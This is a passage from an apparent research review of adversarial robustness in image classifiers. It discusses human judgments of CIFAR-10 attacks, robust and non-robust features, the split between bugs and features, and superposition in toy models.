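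Removing an image from the test may also overstate the model's robustness. AutoAttack's perturbation made the object unrecognizable, but another perturbation within the same budget might have fooled the model and left the object clear. The model's score should stay at 73.71% if such a perturbation exists for all 727 images, but rise to 80.98% if none exists, because all 727 would then count as correct. Finding out would require an attack that searches only for valid images, which Bartoldson and colleagues recommend developing.

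The human score doesn't measure human robustness either, because the attack was designed to fool the model. An attack designed to fool people would probably lower the score. People would also misclassify a few of the 7,371 images they did not see, and a 1% error rate on those images would shrink the gap by about 0.7 points.

Independent judges should repeat the study, and Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz for this purpose. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more recent human test, but it uses a different attack, which lays geometric patterns over larger photographs. Six people classified these images with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. This shows that some attacks leave the object recognizable, but it can't confirm or correct the count of invalid CIFAR-10 images.

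### Are the valid images simply hard?

An image can keep its original class and still be hard to recognize. Even on the 1,902 valid images, the human judges averaged only about 83% accuracy. Some of the model's remaining errors may be on images near the true border between two classes, where mistakes are more excusable.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this idea with artificial images whose true class a program can compute. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images to decide whether a curve crosses itself, and it classified 98.75% of new images correctly. Pixel changes too small to see easily reduced this to 12.86%. They then let the attacker change only the shape of the curve, so that every attacked image was one the program could have drawn, and recomputed the true class after each change. The most effective of these attacks reduced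 accuracy only to 94.8%.

Training with random pixel noise had a similar effect. It made the network much harder to fool with pixel changes, and the remaining errors tended to lie near the true border between the classes, as did its errors on unattacked images. Many of these errors were on curves whose crossing was hard to see.

This supports the view that training can remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the excusable ones. But Kindermans and Staats used random noise instead of adversarial training. Their task also had only two classes and tens of millions of correctly labeled training images. CIFAR-10 models may still make many obvious mistakes. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the average person correctly identified about 1,570 of the valid images that the model got wrong.

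### People fooled by attacks on robust networks

Larger perturbations can fool people much more often. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and showed the images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then chose one of nine animal classes. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

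Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people. But when attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 30 were made on a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When an attack targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph from the target class, within the same budget, had no measurable effect. The attacks worked about equally well at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so the short viewing time probably doesn't explain the errors.

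This is strong evidence that robust networks respond to some of the same patterns as people, but it is weaker evidence about standard benchmarks. A budget of 30 is ten times the one used in training, and Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use budgets of 3 or less. A change of size 30 spread evenly over the image would move every pixel value by about 20/255, compared with at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10. People also needed perturbations about twice as large to make as many errors as a similar robust network. Targeted attacks worked much less well when they came from networks trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the type used on the main CIFAR-10 list.

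Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to the brain in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, using models to design subtle image changes that shift the activity of chosen groups of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The result supports the idea that such models share some patterns with biological vision, but the study didn't test whether people would assign the changed images to a different class.

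### When the model misses a real change

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its old answer after an attack has changed what the image shows. Benchmarks count this as a success because the answer still matches the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at the model's failures, so they could not find such cases. Counting these cases as errors would lower the model's score.

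Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that ordinary networks make this mistake when the size of the change has no limit. They built a network that can run backward, from its outputs to an image. Some of its outputs are the logits, and the rest hold information that does not affect its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the unused outputs of another and ran the network backward. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard ResNet-152. They argue that ordinary training causes this, because once a network can predict the label from a few patterns, training does not push it to use the others.

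*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that adversarial training can make this problem worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. A single limit on perturbation size can't prevent both errors, because the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether the true class has changed. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A network that ignores every change of size 19 will miss the pineapple, but one that resists only smaller changes may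 be fooled by a perturbation as meaningless as the noise.

A better measure of distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. Under a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to images of other classes, so one could classify any image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

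They tested the trade-off on MNIST digits with 40 human judges and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Their program searched for the most similar digit of another class and moved the original toward it. This changed the judges' answer for 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same budget, which changed the answer for 88% of them.

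They then ran these digits through a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at this budget. It gave the original label for 96 of the 100 digits altered by the program, but its answer matched the judges' for only 63. On the digits edited by hand, its answers matched the judges' 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for many of these digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

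Networks adversarially trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Among the digits that the program had successfully changed, an ordinary network matched the judges' labels on 51%, and a network trained at a budget of 0.3 matched them on 16%. Networks trained with larger budgets can still score well on normal test images, because some patterns in a dataset are both robust and misleading. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, although people don't recognize an 8 that way. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits during training reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary one.

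The MNIST budget is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the problem is probably much smaller on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the problem affected only CIFAR-10 defenses with unusually large budgets, such as 32/255. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that the problem also affects some photographs at 8/255.

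### Counterfactuals close to the training data

Changes to an image's content can also harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after a standard training attack. Adversarial training keeps the label "horse," so the network learns to ignore a change that a person would notice. They give only this example and don't estimate how common such images are.

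In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) studied this on a larger scale. They used a diffusion model to make counterfactuals without attacking any of the classifiers they wanted to test. Each step moves the image toward a chosen class and also toward the original photograph, so the result should show the new class with as little change as possible. For each dataset, they made two counterfactuals per class for 10,000 training images, 200,000 in total. A tenth of these kept the image's own class as a comparison.

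Adversarially trained models did very poorly on counterfactuals of a different class, and often gave them the label of the original photograph. As the training budget grew, they also misclassified more of the unaltered training images that had close counterfactuals, and became less confident about them. Confidence correlated with distance to the counterfactuals ($r^2 = 0.39$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.24$ on SVHN). Ordinary models classified nearly all the training images correctly.

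Contradictory training labels could explain this pattern. Suppose a horse image and a dog image are an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 apart. The image halfway between them is 0.5 from each, so training with a budget of 0.5 requires the network to label it both a horse and a dog. On SVHN, many counterfactuals were about 1 away from their originals, and training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 or more. Yeats and colleagues suggest a connection but did not test it. Images close to another class may also be harder to classify, which could also explain the correlations with confidence.

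Yeats and colleagues tested only $\ell_2$ budgets and one type of network, and the diffusion model sometimes failed to change the class of SVHN images. A larger uncertainty is that people might not agree that the content had changed, because Yeats and colleagues checked the counterfactuals with ordinary classifiers, which can respond to patterns that people don't see. If people still saw the original class in many of these images, the adversarially trained models were right to keep the old label.

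## Do adversarially trained models still rely on fragile features?

Adversarially trained models probably still rely on fragile features, though much less than ordinary networks do. In the most direct test so far, about 63% of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget also clearly shifted the outputs of other networks trained the same way. These attacks seem to exploit patterns in the data that many networks learn. But people may rely on some of the same patterns, and more than a third of the attacks had little effect on the other networks.

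The theory behind this test comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. A small perturbation can reverse a faint pattern, so a network that relies on such patterns is easy to fool, even if it has learned nothing false about the data.

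### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

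$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.5. If an attacker can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by 0.2 on every image, the average falls to 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

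These conditions concern averages, so even a robust feature can fail on particular images. In the example with a reduction of 0.2, the attack reverses the feature on every image where $y \cdot f(x)$ started between 0 and 0.2. A network that used only robust features could therefore still have adversarial examples.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that fragile features really do predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabeled:

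1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose another class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict it.
3. Give the image the label of that class. To a person, a picture of a dog might now have the label "frog."
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

When the new labels were random, the second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. When a fixed rule gave all images of one class the same wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

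The result with the fixed rule is better evidence, although the accuracy is lower. With random labels, a perturbation could slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and the network might learn from that. Gabriel Goh showed that such leakage can happen. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule controls for it. If every dog has the label "frog," the visible dog patterns predict "frog" during training. A network that relied on them would misclassify real dogs in the test, so its correct answers must come from what it learned from the perturbations.

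Different networks also seem to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks made against the original network also fooled an ordinary network of that design. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the theory to medical scans.

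Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robust" training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same feature vector as the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them had almost none. This suggests that vulnerability depends partly on which patterns the training data contain.

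### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) uses an artificial dataset to show why a network would rely on fragile features. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

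Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. If $p = 0.95$, the average predicts the label much better than the strong feature does.

An attacker who can shift every feature by $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, which is always near 1 or −1.

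Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off on their dataset. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then for any budget of at least $2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on robust accuracy is 19%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so when the strong and weak features disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attack creates the same kind of disagreement on the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it is right on at most 20% of these inputs, which is 19% of all inputs. With 96% standard accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that used only the strong feature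 would have 95% standard and robust accuracy.

Adversarial training finds that last solution. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on this dataset, it gives a standard and robust accuracy of $p$ for any budget below 1, while ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while an adversarially trained one ignored all pixels whose predictiveness fell below a threshold.

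This model explains well why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but not why adversarially trained networks still fail so often, because the networks in the model stop using weak features entirely. Real patterns probably come in many strengths. If a weak feature had a mean of $0.05y$ and the budget were 0.03, an attack would leave it with a mean of $0.02y$. The feature would still help on average, so an adversarially trained network could still benefit from using it, even though the attack removes most of its value.

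### Why some reliance could survive adversarial training

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a case in which adversarial training reduces the influence of fragile features but doesn't remove it. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. Ordinary training gives each independent direction a weight proportional to $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the class mean in that direction and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance. A direction in which images hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, training learns the same mean but replaces the variance with

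$$\sigma_{r}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget.

Suppose two directions have variances of 0.01 and 1, and the class means are equally far apart in both. Ordinary training gives the narrow direction 100 times the weight of the wide one. Adversarial training with $1/\lambda = 0.1$ learns variances of about 0.137 and 1.19, which reduces the ratio of the weights to about 9. The classifier becomes less sensitive to small changes along the narrow direction, but it still depends on that direction more than on the wide one.

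In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2025) tracked how a two-layer network learns features during training. They used artificial images made of patches, where a few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, like a faint texture. Early in training, a feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. In their simulation, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen had a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sum was 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so with ordinary training the network mainly learned the non-robust feature.

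For roughly the first 150 of 1,000 rounds of adversarial training, the simulated network again mainly learned non-robust features, and it reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. By then the network depended on those features enough for the attack to cancel them, so they nearly stopped growing. The robust features were too strong for the attack to cancel and eventually became much larger. In this account, the non-robust features remain in the network after adversarial training.

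Li and Li observed a similar shift toward robust features in real networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They prove that the trained network has almost no robust errors, assuming a one-step attack. The remaining failures of real networks must therefore come from something the proof leaves out, such as features of intermediate strength or training that stops too early.

Another possibility is that a single neuron mixes robust and fragile components. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up what the network has already learned through ordinary training. In their model, each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. During ordinary training, each neuron learns its own patterns but also ends up with tiny weights for nearly all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call these tiny weights a dense mixture.

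Suppose there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to each other, and an image contains 25 of them at a strength of 0.2. A neuron has a weight of 1 for its own pattern and 0.005 for every other. On a natural image, the small weights contribute at most $25 \times 0.2 \times 0.005 = 0.025$. An attacker whose perturbation can be a fifth of the image's $\ell_2$ length can add 0.002 of every pattern, which contributes $10{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.005 = 0.1$. The same perturbation affects every neuron with a similar mix of weights, so the effects can add up at the output.

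Removing the tiny weights would fix this while leaving the neuron much as it was. In the example, its old and new weights would have a correlation of about 0.89. Allen-Zhu and Li found similarly small changes when they adversarially trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed strongly correlated with their earlier values. However, they started from ordinarily trained networks, so some of that similarity is unsurprising.

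In their theorem, as in Li and Li's, adversarial training makes the model almost perfectly robust. In a toy network in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), it likewise removes all 70 non-robust features. These models show how adversarial training could work, but because it works so well in them, they can't explain why real classifiers still fail. If purification is the right account, an obvious guess is that it is incomplete in real networks, but no one has yet shown this directly.

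### Attacks that don't use shared features

Fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the attack fools one network without affecting others. It lowers the combined loss

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class, $y$ the correct class and the $f_i$ are ten other networks. The first term moves $f$ toward the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one.

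With a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the network it attacked 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as PGD. But it made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with relabeled images. A network trained on PGD images classified 23.7% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the new attack's images. The new attack had fooled the original network without adding anything that helps to classify real images.

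Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns by any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black or white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

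Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all of them do. They added that the attacks that didn't transfer to other networks support their explanation of transfer, since a new network couldn't learn anything from those attacks either.

Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile function that gives the same values on all natural images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but argue that their experiments establish something stronger. If the fragile part of a feature were useless for classifying natural images, a network trained on relabeled images could not have learned to classify natural ones. That seems right for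 ordinary networks, but the experiment doesn't show how much adversarially trained ones still depend on such features.

### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Adversarial training would be less able to reduce a model's reliance on fragile features if those features were parts of robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network might recognize a dog partly by the texture of its nose. The texture is easy to disturb, but it belongs to a larger pattern that people also use.

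In one experiment, networks were trained on images relabeled by a fixed rule, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class, and then tested on images built to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If fragile and robust features were separate, accuracy should have been below chance. On CIFAR-10 it was between 11.1% and 14.3%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. On nine-class ImageNet it was between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but both results suggest that the two kinds overlap. If so, a network may be unable to give up the fragile features without losing part of the robust ones.

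In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether fragile features should be called useful. They built training sets meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them with several methods. Three of these methods don't use labels: the network learns to match altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), fill in missing patches (masked image modeling), or remove noise (diffusion). They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the labels from what each network had learned.

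Li and colleagues divided each training method's accuracy with robust or non-robust features by its accuracy with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to a training method, similar to a backdoor trigger.

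This is a good reason not to treat fragile features as general facts about what images show. It matters less for the security of classifiers, because the classifiers on robustness leaderboards learn from labels, and an attacker can exploit any shortcut that works for such training.

### Telling features from bugs

The question for adversarially trained models is how many of their errors come from features in the data and how many from bugs, meaning flaws of a single trained network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimate this by showing each attacked image to four other networks. These have the same design and training as the network under attack but started from different random weights. If their average output $\tilde{f}$ changes too, the attack has probably altered something they all learned from the data. The measure is

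$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde{f}(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde{f}(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

where $x_{src}$ is the original image and $x_{adv}$ the attacked one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between natural images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the other networks respond to the attack as if a natural frog had been replaced by a natural deer, and a value near 0 means that they hardly respond at all.

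To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues trained networks on relabeled attacks made with Nakkiran's method. With random labels, these networks reached only 11.3% accuracy on normal images, compared with 62.0% for networks trained on ordinary PGD attacks. They also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored attacked images, as in training. Images with ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those with non-transferring attacks returned to the correct class. Bugs by this measure therefore contain little that a network can learn from, and most disappear when the image changes slightly.

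The table shows their main results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, attacked with 100 steps of targeted PGD. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below each value.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
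| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

In both networks, small attacks often exploit bugs and larger ones mostly change shared features, but the switch comes at a much larger budget in the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that changes shared features enough to fool the network. It averaged about 3/255 for the ordinary network and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN the increase was smaller, from about 5/255 to 11/255.

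### What the errors at 8/255 consist of

At the usual budget, 9.0% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network hardly affected the other networks, 27.6% had a small effect, and 63.4% scored above 0.10. The network misclassified 38.4% of test images under attack, including 12.2% that it already got wrong. If one counts 0.10 as the limit for a bug, bugs account for errors on about 10% to 14% of all test images, and shared features for about 17% to 24%. (The lower figures leave out the images that the network got wrong without an attack.)

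The other measurement gives a similar estimate. The smallest perturbation that changes shared features has a mean size of 0.051 and a standard deviation of 0.024, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. If the sizes were roughly Gaussian, that budget would be large enough to change shared features in about a fifth of images.

Adversarial training protects against bugs as well as fragile features, but it doesn't eliminate either. At a budget of 3/255, attacks that score below 0.10 fool the ordinary network on more than a third of test images, while attacks of every kind reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4.6 points. Larger budgets make the comparison less reliable, because PGD keeps raising the target class's probability after the prediction has changed. At 8/255, it can go well beyond the nearest bug in an ordinary network and alter shared features too. Only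 0.2% of successful attacks on the ordinary network score below 0.10 at that budget, but this doesn't show that adversarial training makes bugs more common.

Removing bugs alone helps little against larger attacks. Crawford and colleagues trained another network without attacks, using sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the network's shared features were as easy to change as before, and its accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.6%. These results are good support for Engstrom and colleagues' reply to Nakkiran. Crawford and colleagues did not test whether combining this method with adversarial training would remove the remaining bugs.

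The 63.4% figure measures reliance on fragile features only indirectly, and it could be too high. The measure detects any change that several networks respond to, including changes that people would notice. If an attack makes a frog look like a deer, the other networks should respond, and the attack will count as using shared features. Some of the 63.4% probably consists of such invalid images, though we can't simply subtract the 28% that Bartoldson and colleagues found, because they tested a different network with a stronger attack. A score just above 0.10 is also far from the 1 that a natural change of class would produce, and Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range.

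The figure could also be too low. Springer and colleagues point out that a robust pattern can have many fragile parts that predict the class equally well, and each network may learn a different selection of them. An attack on a real pattern in the data that only one of the five networks had learned would therefore count as a bug.

The mix of errors also varies between datasets. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 on SVHN had 63.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, and only 9.4% of successful attacks on it scored below 0.10. The CIFAR-10 network is also much less robust than the top-ranked model, for which no comparable measurement exists.

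### Why "robust" training images are not enough

Ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" images works much less well than adversarial training, though one might expect the two to work equally well if fragile features in the data cause most of the errors. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, their network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, far above the ordinary network's 3.7%. At 8/255 it had 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

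Li and colleagues had found a similar gap. Their best network trained on robust images reached 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and training without labels on such images gave almost no robustness. They took these results as evidence that removing fragile features from the data is not enough, because the network itself has other weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues found that bugs, one possible weakness of this kind, explain little of the gap. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained with robust images scored below 0.10. Most of the successful attacks used shared features, so the network seems to have learned fragile features even from images that were supposed to lack them.

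To see what this network had learned, they used it to build another set of "robust" images. Images built with an adversarially trained network look like the target class. The images built with this network still looked like the unrelated starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. They judged the resemblance by eye and did not measure it.

Their explanation builds on the overlap that Springer and colleagues described. An image of a robust pattern also contains the pattern's fragile parts, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on those parts alone. The training images limit which patterns are available, but not how the network uses them to compute its answer. Adversarial training attacks the current network at every step, which penalizes the network for depending too heavily on the fragile parts.

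## Can overlap between features explain the remaining failures?

Overlap between features can make a network easy to fool, but there is little evidence that it causes most of the errors adversarially trained classifiers still make. In very small artificial networks, more overlap makes attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduces the overlap. The evidence from real image classifiers is mixed. Adversarial training seems to simplify the features of some networks and increase the number of features in others. Removing most of the overlap from the last layer of an ordinary classifier hardly changed its accuracy under attack.

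### How small overlaps add up

Research on overlap uses "feature" to mean a direction in activation space, not the value of a single channel. A layer then represents an input as a weighted sum of directions:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. One direction might represent fur and another wheels, each spread over many channels.

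A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. It works best when most features are absent from most inputs. One network had two dimensions to store five features. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

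The cost is interference. To read the value of feature $j$, a later layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$ and gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right comes entirely from other features. On a natural input it is usually small, because few features are present. The network can then filter it out by subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero. An attacker can make the sum large by changing many features slightly, so that all the contributions have the same sign.

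Suppose there are 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or roughly 0.2. If a natural input contains two other features with a value of 0.5 each, they shift the target feature by at most $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. Suppose an attacker instead changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively. The total change has a length of $\sqrt{99} \times 0.05 \approx 0.5$, but the target moves by $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1.0$. Without overlap, a change of the same length could move the target by only 0.5, even if the attacker changed only the target.

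The example assumes the attacker can set feature values directly. A real attacker changes pixels, and the effect of a pixel change on 99 features depends on all the layers in between, so these numbers don't apply to an image classifier.

### Toy models

In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the inputs are lists of feature values, so the attacker really can change features directly. The network compresses a list $x$ and then tries to restore it:

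$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so overlap is easy to measure. With attacks a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

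Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the idea using models that store 100 features in 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data in which features were present from 100% down to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to fool. They then trained a second set of models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models were harder to fool and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust model as in the robust one.

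However, the amount of superposition did not fully determine robustness. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though the models still stored more features than they had dimensions. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others. Adversarial training might also protect the models in some way unrelated to overlap.

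*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reproduced the reduction in overlap in models of the same size and found that adversarially trained models drop more features. In its artificial data, the fragile features that these models drop are only a thirtieth as strong as the robust ones, though ordinary models can sometimes store all 100 features. Adversarial training may discard weak features because an attack can easily erase them, which would leave more room for the rest. Overlap could therefore fall as a by-product, whether or not it was the problem.

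A toy classifier gives better evidence that overlap alone can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress its input through a narrow layer and then pick the class with the most evidence in that input. When this layer had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When it had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

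### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

In a trained image classifier, no one knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z$$

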